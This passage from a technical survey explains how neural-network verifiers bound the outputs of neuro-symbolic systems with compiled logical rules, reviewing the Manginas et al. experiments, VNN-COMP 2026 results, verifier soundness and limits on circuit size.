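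Small perturbations are a harder case because they typically move every concept's probability a little and leave its truth uncertain. Each concept then involves both a choice, between the lower and upper ends of its interval, and a chance event, whether the concept is true. A constrained circuit must handle all the choices first. If the answer depends on every concept, each combination of choices leaves a different formula for the lower part of the circuit, because the two ends of an interval give the concept different probabilities. The circuit can't merge these formulas, so it needs at least 2ᵐ separate nodes for m uncertain concepts. Constrained compilation then amounts to listing the corners in advance. It remains useful when only a few sensors are compromised, or when all but a handful of the concepts in the rules have fixed probabilities.

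## One relaxation for network and rules together, 2025

Exact bounds through the rules are impractical to compute for many systems, so Manginas and colleagues compute bounds that are safe but may be loose, both for the networks and for the reasoning layer. Compiled rules consist of additions, subtractions and multiplications, which also occur inside neural networks, so an existing verifier can treat the networks and the rules as a single larger network. Theirs was the first method to pass one relaxation through both parts. Their paper won the best paper award at the field's annual conference, according to *Best Paper at NeSy 2025* (2025), a note by one of the authors.

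### From rules to a single graph

The method has four steps:

1. A compiler turns the rules into an SDD and then into an arithmetic circuit.
2. The user builds one module in a machine-learning library such as PyTorch. It contains all the networks and the circuit, and the networks' output probabilities feed the circuit's leaves.
3. The library exports the module as an ONNX graph. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a file format that lists a network's operations and the connections between them. Most network verifiers read it.
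4. The verifier receives the graph, an image x and a perturbation size ε. It returns a lower and an upper bound on the probability of the answer.

In the driving example, the graph starts with one branch for each network. The action selector's branch ends in a softmax and the detector's in a sigmoid. Indexing operations then pick out the four concept probabilities, and a few arithmetic operations compute the answer.

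Marra and colleagues list as an open research challenge how to establish when guarantees on individual components extend to the complete system. A joint graph avoids that question, at least for systems that can be written as one graph, because the proof applies directly to the complete function.

Any verifier that reads ONNX can do the last step if it supports every operation in the graph. Marabou could not process the full graph because it lacked softmax and tensor indexing. Manginas and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, the library that applies a bounding rule to each operation, and chose interval bound propagation (IBP) as the rule.

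The table shows the last steps of such a computation, with invented numbers. It starts from the intervals for both networks' raw scores.

| Quantity | How IBP obtains it | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(red light) | Sigmoid of a score between −3 and −2 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| p(car in front) | Sigmoid of a score between −2.5 and −1.5 | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| p(accelerate) | Softmax, with a lead of 1.5 to 2.5 over braking | 0.818 | 0.924 |
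| p(brake) | The same softmax | 0.076 | 0.182 |
| Clear road | (1 − red light) · (1 − car in front) | 0.720 | 0.880 |
| Accelerating on a clear road | Previous row times p(accelerate) | 0.589 | 0.814 |
| **Answer** | Previous row plus p(brake) | **0.665** | **0.996** |

The lower bound is above 0.5, so the system is robust for this image and this ε. The bound is also lower than necessary. If the two action probabilities had to add up to 1, the lowest possible answer would be 0.741.

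### Bounding a product

Multiplication is the only operation in the circuit that needs a new relaxation, since additions and subtractions are linear. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y, then in general the interval for xy runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. Probabilities are never negative, so here the interval is lₓ · l_y to uₓ · u_y.

Linear bound propagation needs planes above and below the product instead of two numbers. The usual choice is the McCormick relaxation, a standard tool in optimisation. It follows from the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Because x − lₓ and y − l_y are both at least 0, so is (x − lₓ) · (y − l_y), and expanding this gives the first line below. The other three pairs of endpoints give the rest:

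xy ≥ l_y · x + lₓ · y − lₓ · l_y
xy ≥ u_y · x + uₓ · y − uₓ · u_y
xy ≤ l_y · x + uₓ · y − uₓ · l_y
xy ≤ u_y · x + lₓ · y − lₓ · u_y

Each plane touches the product along two edges of the rectangle of possible values. The error is greatest at the opposite corner, where it equals the product of the two interval widths. Splitting is worthwhile because halving both widths cuts the largest error to a quarter. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) tightens linear bounds this way in a related problem, verifying networks meant to serve as proof that a controlled system stays within a safe region. The program adaptively refines the regions over which it computes bounds. Refining regions works better for a robot's state, which may take only a few numbers to describe, than for an image.

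### What a joint graph can preserve

Planes are worth the trouble because they remain functions of the image. In the earlier example, the action selector gives accelerating a probability of 0.9, and the detector's outputs for a red light and a car in front can each rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The answer is 0.1 + 0.9 · (1 − red light) · (1 − car in front). If both outputs rise to 0.4 together, the answer falls to 0.424 and the system reports a violation.

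Now suppose they cannot rise together. Perhaps the only doubtful object in the image is a tail light, and any change that makes it look more like a traffic signal makes it look less like part of a car. Let t, between −1 and 1, stand for the change to the image, and let

1 − red light = 0.75 + 0.15t  and  1 − car in front = 0.75 − 0.15t.

Each factor still ranges from 0.6 to 0.9. Their true product is 0.5625 − 0.0225t², which never falls below 0.54, so the answer never falls below 0.586 and the system is robust.

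IBP multiplies the lower bounds of the two factors, 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, and gives a lower bound of 0.424 on the answer, so the proof fails. The first McCormick plane gives 0.6 times the sum of the two factors, minus 0.36. The terms in t cancel in that sum, so it is always 1.5 and the bound is 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. Linear bounds therefore give the exact minimum of the answer, 0.586, and prove robustness.

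Real networks are not linear in the image, so relaxing them introduces errors before the circuit begins, and part of the cancellation is lost. Relaxing the network and circuit together would also gain nothing if one change to the image raised both outputs as far as possible, because 0.424 would then be the true minimum.

Manginas and colleagues used only IBP in their experiments and so gave up this advantage. IBP passes only a lower and an upper bound from one operation to the next, so running it on the joint graph gives the same result as running it on each network and then on the circuit with the resulting concept intervals. The joint graph made the method convenient to apply with existing software but did not tighten its bounds. Manginas and colleagues mention symbolic interval propagation, a relative of linear bound propagation, as future work.

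Anyone who makes that change should also check how the graph receives the image. The driving graph that Manginas and colleagues exported has an input of 2 × 3 × 240 × 320 numbers, enough for two images, and a split operation sends one half to each network. If the verifier may perturb the two halves independently, linear bounds could still link the red light to the car in front, since one network predicts both, but they could not link either to the action, which the other network predicts.

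### Adding up to six handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST addition and made the rules larger while keeping the network fixed. Two digits can add up to 17 in two ways and five digits in 4,335 ways, so the circuit grows quickly.

One network reads every digit. It has two convolutional layers with pooling, two linear layers and a softmax. After ordinary training on 60,000 labelled digits, it recognised 98% of the test digits. Manginas and colleagues used each of the 10,000 test images once, which makes 5,000 sums of two digits but only 2,000 sums of five. They tried two to six digits with ε at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and allowed 72 hours for each of the fifteen combinations. They compared three methods:

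- The **end-to-end method** runs IBP on the joint graph, using a single processor thread.
- The **solver hybrid** runs IBP on the network only. The optimiser Gurobi then searches for the exact extremes of the circuit's polynomial within the resulting intervals, using up to 1,024 threads.
- **Marabou** answers exactly, but only for the digit network without the rules.

The end-to-end method finished all fifteen combinations. At ε = 0.01, the hybrid verified no sums of five or six digits before time ran out. At ε = 0.001, it verified fewer than 5% of the sums of six digits, and the reported running time is averaged over only those verified sums, so it probably understates the true running time. Larger perturbations slow the hybrid because wider intervals give the solver more to search, whereas IBP performs the same operations whatever the width.

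Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images, and at that rate the full test set would take 36 days. Manginas and colleagues note that this is several orders of magnitude slower than their method, even though Marabou handled only part of the task. The comparison is a little unfair to exact methods, because IBP may fail to reach an answer and α,β-CROWN generally does better than Marabou in competitions.

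For ε = 0.001, Manginas and colleagues also report how many sums each method certified. The last two columns of the table are simple calculations for comparison. One raises the network's 98% accuracy to the power of the number of digits. The other assumes each digit independently has a 95.2% chance of being certifiable, a value chosen to match the two-digit result.

| Digits | Certified, end-to-end | Certified, solver hybrid | All digits read correctly (0.98ⁿ) | Independent digits (0.952ⁿ) |
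|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 96.0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 94.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 92.2% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

The accuracy column is an approximate ceiling on verified robustness. If a proof must show that the correct sum stays the most probable one, the system must first get the sum right, and errors in two digits rarely cancel out. At five digits, the end-to-end method is about 14 percentage points below this ceiling.

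The last column follows the results closely, so most of the decline down the table comes from longer sums having more digits that might be hard to certify. Looser bounds in the reasoning circuit account for a much smaller loss. The two methods differ by two sums out of 3,333 at three digits and by roughly 33 out of 2,000 at five.

The difference, however, grows abruptly from 0.12 percentage points at four digits to 1.64 at five, and the average bounds also diverge. At four digits, the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum are 0.763 and 0.965 with the end-to-end method and 0.764 and 0.962 with the hybrid. At five digits, they are 0.716 and 0.958 with the end-to-end method and 0.731 and 0.928 with the hybrid. The hybrid did not finish at six digits, so it is unknown whether the gap keeps widening.

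A small difference between the two methods doesn't show that either is close to the true robustness. Both start from the same IBP intervals for the digits, so the comparison measures only the precision lost in the circuit. Some of the sums that neither method certified may still be robust. An attack on those sums would have shown how many are vulnerable.

Addition is also a favourable test for interval bounds. One can write the probability of a sum as a total of products of digit probabilities, without any subtraction. Raising a digit probability then never lowers the result, so interval arithmetic gives the exact extremes over the box for any number of digits. The difference between the two methods must therefore come from the compiled form of the circuit or from extra constraints in the solver, such as requiring each digit's probabilities to sum to 1. Rules that use a concept both directly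 and in negated form, like the exclusive or in the previous section, would be a harder test.

### The driving experiment

The second experiment had few rules and large inputs, the reverse of the first. It used ROAD-R, a collection of 22 dashcam videos in which people have marked road users, their actions and their positions. Manginas and colleagues took one frame every two seconds and kept those that obey the two driving rules. In the remaining frames, the vehicle stands still if there is a red light or a car stopped in front of it, and moves otherwise. This left 3,143 frames, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

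The detector and the action selector each have six layers, four convolutional and two linear. After ordinary training, the detector reached 97.2% accuracy and the action selector 96.3%. These figures may be too high. A vehicle waiting at a red light produces almost the same picture every two seconds, so if the frames were split at random into training and test sets, many test frames had a near copy in the training set.

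Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image at every perturbation size, or less than a minute for the whole test set. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of images out of 628. The second column of the table assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1, in which case one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

| ε | Share of one grey level | Images certified | Certified robustness |
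|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/392 | 608 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 1/78 | 582 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 1/39 | 519 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 1/8 | 39 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.00% |

The running times are impressive for inputs of 230,400 numbers, and none of the solver-based methods described earlier has handled inputs of comparable size. But the perturbations are smaller than one grey level, so an 8-bit file, which stores only whole levels, cannot represent them. The certificates therefore do not cover even a faint change in light that moves one pixel to the next level. They do cover smaller differences that arise later, for example when a program shrinks a larger frame and keeps fractional values.

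Manginas and colleagues give ε without stating the pixel scale, but the conclusion does not depend on it. On other common scales, such as −1 to 1 or 0 to 255, one grey level is larger than 0.004, so the perturbations are an even smaller fraction of it. The same reservation applies to the certified sums in the digit experiment, where ε = 0.001 is also about a quarter of a grey level.

The zero in the last row means that IBP proved nothing, not that an attacker could make the system break the rules on every image. IBP most likely failed because of the networks. For small ε, the intervals widen roughly in proportion to ε, and ordinary training does nothing to limit this widening over six layers. Most of the error builds up before the circuit starts, so the rules contribute little. Manginas and colleagues found the hybrid's results nearly identical here for this reason and left them out.

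They expect certified training to substantially increase the perturbations that can be certified, and earlier results support this. After IBP training, Gowal and colleagues could certify nearly all single MNIST digits at ε = 0.1, a perturbation a hundred times as large as the one used for the table of sums. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a combination of certified training with compiled rules, or any other direct extension of the method. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), which cites the method, addresses a different threat, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training.

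### What the driving property leaves out

Even at a larger ε, a certificate from this experiment would guarantee less about safety than one might expect, because the two rules compare the networks' outputs with each other, not with what is actually on the road. The table lists what can happen at a real red light when there is no car in front.

| Detector reports | Action selector chooses | Rules | Result on the road |
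|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Brake | Satisfied | The vehicle stops, as it should |
| Nothing | Brake | Satisfied | The vehicle stops, but the detector is wrong |
| Red light | Accelerate | Broken | The vehicle runs the light |
| Nothing | Accelerate | Satisfied | The vehicle runs the light |

The vehicle runs the light in two of the four cases, and the rules catch only one of them. The other can still get a high safety score from the verifier. If the detector gives a red light and a car 0.02 each and the action selector gives accelerating 0.98, the score is 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.98 · 0.98 = 0.961, far above the threshold. The verifier would then certify that the two networks, both wrong, continue to agree under small changes to the image.

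Conversely, the system can report a violation of the rules when the vehicle is driving correctly. This happens on an empty road if the detector reports a red light that isn't there and the action selector rightly accelerates. A vehicle that always brakes would satisfy both rules on every image, so it would count as perfectly robust.

Joint errors matter more here because the two networks probably tend to fail on the same images, given how the experiment selected its frames. In every selected frame, the vehicle stands still exactly when there is a red light or a car stopped in front. The action selector could therefore learn to brake by recognizing the same things as the detector, from the same images, and a change that hides a red light from one network may well hide it from the other. The selection also removed many frames that occur in real traffic, such as a vehicle waiting for a pedestrian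 on an otherwise clear road. These frames obey the rules as written, and keeping them would have made the two networks' tasks less alike.

The rules do not fix the meaning of the concepts either. They treat a red light and a car in front the same way, so a detector with the two labels swapped would satisfy them just as well. This is a form of the shortcut problem. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that the problem can arise even when all the constraints hold. Here the detector learned from labelled frames, which rules out a complete swap, but a system trained only on whether its answers are right could still learn one.

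The same graph could support a stricter check on labelled test images with almost no extra computation. For each frame that people have labelled as showing a red light, the verifier would have to prove that p(brake) stays above 0.5 throughout the ε-ball, whatever the detector's output. This check catches both dangerous rows in the table. Because it needs a label for every frame, engineers can use it before deployment but not on the road, where the detector is the system's only source of information about the light.

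## How large a network can be verified, as measured up to 2026

The driving experiment certified only tiny perturbations, but using a stronger verifier than interval bound propagation (IBP), or using certified training for the networks, might allow much larger ones to be certified. The best evidence on this comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, which tests every tool on the same problems under comparable conditions.

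### How the competition works

A problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Every tool reads networks in the ONNX format and properties in VNN-LIB, a language made for this purpose. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of similar cost. A team can choose, for example, a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual processor cores, or one with 64 cores and no graphics processor. Teams choose their tools' settings before the final test instances become public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

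A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guessed would gain on average only if it were right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark (a set of related instances) gets 100. A tool that meets the time limit earns no extra points for speed.

### Results in 2026

The main track of 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points and settled 94% of the instances. Vibecheck came second and settled 92%, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT, in third and fourth place, settled 79% and 78%. Vibecheck was new to the competition, and according to its developers' description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote it over two months.

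These shares are inflated because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%. The table shows its results on some of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
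| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ML4ACOPF | Planning power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
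| ViT | Photographs, 10 classes | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Signs, 43 classes | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

For the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and ViT image benchmarks, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify. For ViT, they also removed images on which an attack succeeded. A result of 80% on CIFAR-100 therefore means 80% of a fairly hard selection, not 80% of ordinary test images.

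Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16, the largest network, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger ViT network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties and did not resolve 77 of the 200 for ViT. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, and others allow every pixel to change. Fifteen proofs took less than half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues do not state the perturbation size, so these results do not establish that a network of this size is robust to a visible change. When few inputs vary, or inputs vary only slightly, most neurons remain stable, and stable neurons add almost no work for a verifier.

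The ViT networks are vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of an image against one another. Attention multiplies computed values together and applies softmax many times, and both operations are harder to bound than a ReLU. The perturbation size was 1/255, or one grey level.

A different tool, ACT, received the official score for ViT after reporting a proof for all 200 instances, in about a second each. There are good reasons to doubt these proofs, since ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and received ten penalties on other benchmarks. ACT got full marks on ViT because no tool produced a counterexample, but the benchmark's proposers warn that their selection of instances may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

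Two other benchmarks remain far from solved. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which use weights and signals of +1 or −1, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances. On the new Challenging Certified Training benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 instances and the runner-up settled 33. Results were better for YOLO, a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved for 66 of 72 images that at least one predicted box still identifies the object correctly under every allowed change.

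### Progress since 2017

In 2017, Reluplex needed about 4.6 days to prove one property for 41 ACAS Xu networks and timed out on four others. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, including that property on all 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, but most tools now also compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and split only the cases that these bounds leave undecided.

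The competition's main track has also grown, from the 16 benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025 to 24 in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

Progress on image classifiers with visible perturbations has been much slower. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached 32.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Ladner and colleagues list a network for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark among state-of-the-art certified classifiers, and it reaches 35.49%, a gain of 3.45 percentage points in eight years.

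### Networks limit the results more than verifiers do

A verifier may fail to certify an image because the network misclassifies it or has an adversarial example nearby, in which case there is no robustness to prove. Otherwise, the network is robust but the verifier's bounds are too loose or its search takes too long. Results for the models behind Challenging Certified Training help separate these causes. α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network, and because it is a complete verifier, any image it neither certified nor left undecided must have a counterexample. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction on this basis.

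| Images and perturbation size | Network | Classified correctly | Certified | Undecided | Correct but not robust, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |

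At 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy from 35.49% to at most 36.83%. Almost all of the remaining loss comes from the network, which misclassifies 43% of the images and can be attacked successfully on another 20%. Better training might reduce both kinds of error.

The verifier matters more at 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many undecided images. If all of those are robust, the wide network is more robust, at 74.61% against at most 72.62%. Nobody can tell which is more robust until the searches finish, which makes it harder to choose between networks.

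All these networks went through certified training. Networks with ordinary training, like those in the driving experiment, tend to be worse on both counts.

### What single-neuron relaxations cannot do

Loose bounds have a cause that better engineering cannot fully remove. Consider a network that returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the bound on the output becomes (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1. IBP gives a bound of 2. The upper line is already the tightest one that holds for this neuron, so adjusting its slope doesn't tighten the bound.

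Replacing a network with another that computes the same function cannot always make its bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a class of functions that includes the maximum of two numbers, no ReLU network computes the function in a way that lets a single-neuron relaxation find its exact range on every box. IBP has even stricter limits. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for any network that classifies three points, there is a valid robustness property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

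These theorems concern bounds computed without case splitting. In the example, two cases are enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the output is x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₂ otherwise. Constraints that involve several neurons, such as the cutting planes in α,β-CROWN, can also give tighter bounds than single-neuron relaxations allow.

Case splitting takes much more computation as networks grow deeper. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees that α,β-CROWN built on small image classifiers. They report a tree size of 163 for the smaller of two MNIST networks and 2,535 for the deeper one. They noticed that the bound usually improves with every split along a branch, so the point where a proof first succeeds can be found without checking every step. Their program splits several neurons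 at once and searches backwards if it has gone too far. This reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%, which is useful but small compared with the fifteenfold difference in tree size.

The Relusplitter benchmark shows that the difficulty of verifying a network depends on how the network represents its function. Its generator turns stable neurons in an existing network into unstable ones without changing any output. The answer to each verification query stays the same, so any extra difficulty comes from the bounds. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that combines an attack with linear bounds and never splits, settled 52.

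### Worst-case hardness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The third possible limit is the difficulty of the problem itself. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, but results on the SAT ReLU benchmark suggest that this seldom stops a verifier in practice. The benchmark translates random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and four tools solved all 100 instances. Modern SAT solvers also solve random formulas of this size easily, so the result does not contradict the theory, which concerns how hard the worst formulas become as their size grows.

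NP-completeness does not establish how fast the running time must grow. For that, researchers usually relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the result.

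A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a SAT ReLU network with c + 2v hidden neurons. Under the hypothesis, it was enough to consider hard formulas in which c is proportional to v, so the number of neurons was also proportional to v. A verifier whose running time was subexponential in the number of neurons would have contradicted the hypothesis by solving 3-SAT too quickly. The hypothesis therefore implied that verification time had to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but this argument no longer works.

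A finer bound took the number of inputs into account. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons is linear on each of roughly nᵈ regions, and a program can list them all. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that no method is much faster than this enumeration if the hypothesis holds. Their reduction is still correct, but it no longer rules out a much faster method.

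The hardness results in earlier sections do not depend on the hypothesis. Network verification remains NP-complete, counting worlds #P-complete, and finding exact bounds through the rules NP^PP-complete. The new 3-SAT algorithm also does not immediately produce a faster verifier, because translating a general network into a 3-SAT formula requires many extra variables for the arithmetic on its weights. A running time that is subexponential in the size of that formula can still be longer than the time needed to try every combination of neuron states.

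### What a neuro-symbolic system needs from a verifier

Most competition networks output raw scores, whereas a neuro-symbolic system applies a softmax or sigmoid to those scores and then multiplies the resulting probabilities. It may also contain several networks that take the same image as input. Until 2026, the standard property language had no good way to express this. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users had to merge their networks into one file, which differed from the files they deployed, and verifiers could not share bounds between copies of the same network.

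In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare several networks, refer to their hidden layers, and add, subtract, multiply and compare their values. Since a query describes a violation, the one for the driving example would declare the detector and the action selector and make three assertions:

- both networks receive the same image
- every pixel value is within ε of its original value
- brake + accelerate · (1 − red light) · (1 − car in front) ≤ 0.5

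The first assertion would remove the ambiguity in the driving graph of Manginas and colleagues, whose input can hold two images. The language has no softmax or sigmoid, so these functions would stay inside the networks. A large compiled circuit would also be easier to keep in an ONNX graph than to write as a formula.

Every benchmark in the main track of 2026 had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and four smaller benchmarks existed only in that format. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored on all four. One of the four concerns a nonlinear model of adaptive cruise control, and α,β-CROWN reported an answer for all 50 of its instances.

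A verifier must also be able to tighten its bounds on products. Traditional branch and bound splits on whether a ReLU is active or inactive, but a product has no such states to split on. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced GenBaB, which instead splits the range of an intermediate value. GenBaB reuses existing linear bounds to estimate which split would help most, and looks up good splitting points in a precomputed table. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

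The rule "exactly one of a and b is true" illustrates the effect. For probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP returned 0.32 to 0.72 instead of the exact 0.48 to 0.52. Splitting both ranges at 0.5 gives four cases:

| Range of a | Range of b | IBP bounds on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
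| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.40 to 0.60 |

Together the cases give a range of 0.40 to 0.61, about half the original width, and further splits narrow it more. In a neuro-symbolic system the verifier could split on a few concept probabilities, which takes far less computation than splitting on 230,400 pixel values. Unlike with ReLU networks, however, no finite number of splits makes the bounds on a product exact, so the search may never end if the true minimum lies exactly at the threshold.

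ML4ACOPF is the closest competition benchmark to a network followed by fixed rules. A ReLU network predicts how to run a power grid, and fixed equations then compute how badly the prediction violates physical limits. The equations contain squares, sines and cosines, and are part of the same graph as the network. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, and SuperSimple, without splitting, settled 17. This is encouraging for compiled rules, which contain only additions, subtractions and multiplications. However, the power networks have at most 402 inputs, and a logical circuit may contain many thousands of products.

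### Whether the verifiers can be trusted

Most of the competition's verdicts that a property holds are not independently checked. A reported violation comes with an input that the organisers can test, but a tool that reports a proof supplies nothing to check, and its answer stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. An unsound tool can therefore score well. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range satisfies it. Its developer calls these results unsound, but in 2026 the tool earned full marks on two benchmarks and 84 of 100 points on ACAS Xu.

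The organisers recorded more than 1,100 wrong answers and invalid or missing counterexamples in 2026. Agate, an early prototype, accounted for 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. Having no detected errors is reassuring but doesn't prove that a tool is sound, least of all when an AI system wrote its code in two months.

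SoundnessBench is a benchmark for detecting false proofs. It includes instances with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these instances must be wrong. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples in the 60 instances, while PyRAT found 7. A tool that misses a counterexample makes no false claim if it answers "unknown".

Rounding can make it unclear which answer is right. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated a property's conditions by a small tolerance. A property could hold exactly but fail within that tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output met the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the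 tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool that had reported a proof.

The cruise-control results suggest that this happened at least once. On the benchmark's 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so their results must conflict on at least one instance, and neither tool received a penalty.

Rounding matters more when ε is tiny. The smallest perturbation in the driving experiment, 0.00001, is only about 170 times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just below 1, so rounding errors that accumulate over several layers may not be negligible in comparison. Szász and colleagues had to tamper with their networks to make real-number proofs fail, but with such a small ε even ordinary rounding could matter if the margin is small. VNN-LIB 2.0 helps by requiring a numeric type for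 every input and output, which distinguishes queries about 32-bit numbers from queries about real numbers. Its definition is also formal enough for Roy and colleagues to express it in the proof assistant Agda.

Another approach is to check a verifier's work with a small, trusted program, as researchers have also done with Marabou. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant. It represents a network as a graph of precisely defined operations, and the same graph can be evaluated with real numbers, 32-bit numbers, intervals or linear bounds. An outside verifier such as CROWN can compute the bounds quickly, and Lean then checks the certificate against the graph, so an error in the verifier cannot produce a false guarantee.

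George and colleagues point out that exporting a network from one format to another can change how it pads images or orders its data. The certificate then applies to a different computation from the intended one, even if its bounds are correct. TorchLean avoids the export by using one graph for both execution and verification, but its proof does not cover the fast code for graphics processors, whose correctness is an explicit assumption. A neuro-symbolic system would also need its rule compiler checked, because a compiler that mistranslates the rules would give the verifier the wrong circuit to certify.

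## Reasoning when the full circuit is too large, 2023 to 2026

For some rule sets, the compiler runs out of time or memory before it produces a circuit for the verifier to certify. Researchers have found several ways to compute answers anyway, but they designed most of them for training, where a rough answer is often good enough. A rough answer is not enough for a robustness proof, because its bounds must hold for every image in the ε-ball.

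### What makes a circuit grow

One cause is how tightly the rules connect the concepts. When the rules are written as clauses, they can be drawn as a graph with a point for each concept and a line between any two concepts that share a clause. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree, n for an n-by-n square grid of points, and n − 1 for a graph in which all n points are joined to each other. For a formula with n concepts and treewidth w, a compiler can build an SDD whose size is at most proportional to n · 2ʷ. In the driving rules, every clause contains "brake" and no clause links two of the other concepts, so the graph is a star and its treewidth is 1.

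A constraint with high treewidth can still have a small circuit. The rule that at most one of n concepts is true needs a clause for every pair, which gives a treewidth of n − 1. But a circuit that tests the concepts in turn needs about 2n nodes, because it only has to track whether one has been true so far.

The size of an OBDD also depends on the order in which it tests the variables. Suppose a system raises an alarm if any of twenty cameras detects a person (aᵢ) in a closed area (bᵢ). An OBDD that tests a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, … needs forty nodes. If it tests all the a's first, it needs more than a million, because each of the 2²⁰ combinations of their values leaves a different condition to check on the b's.

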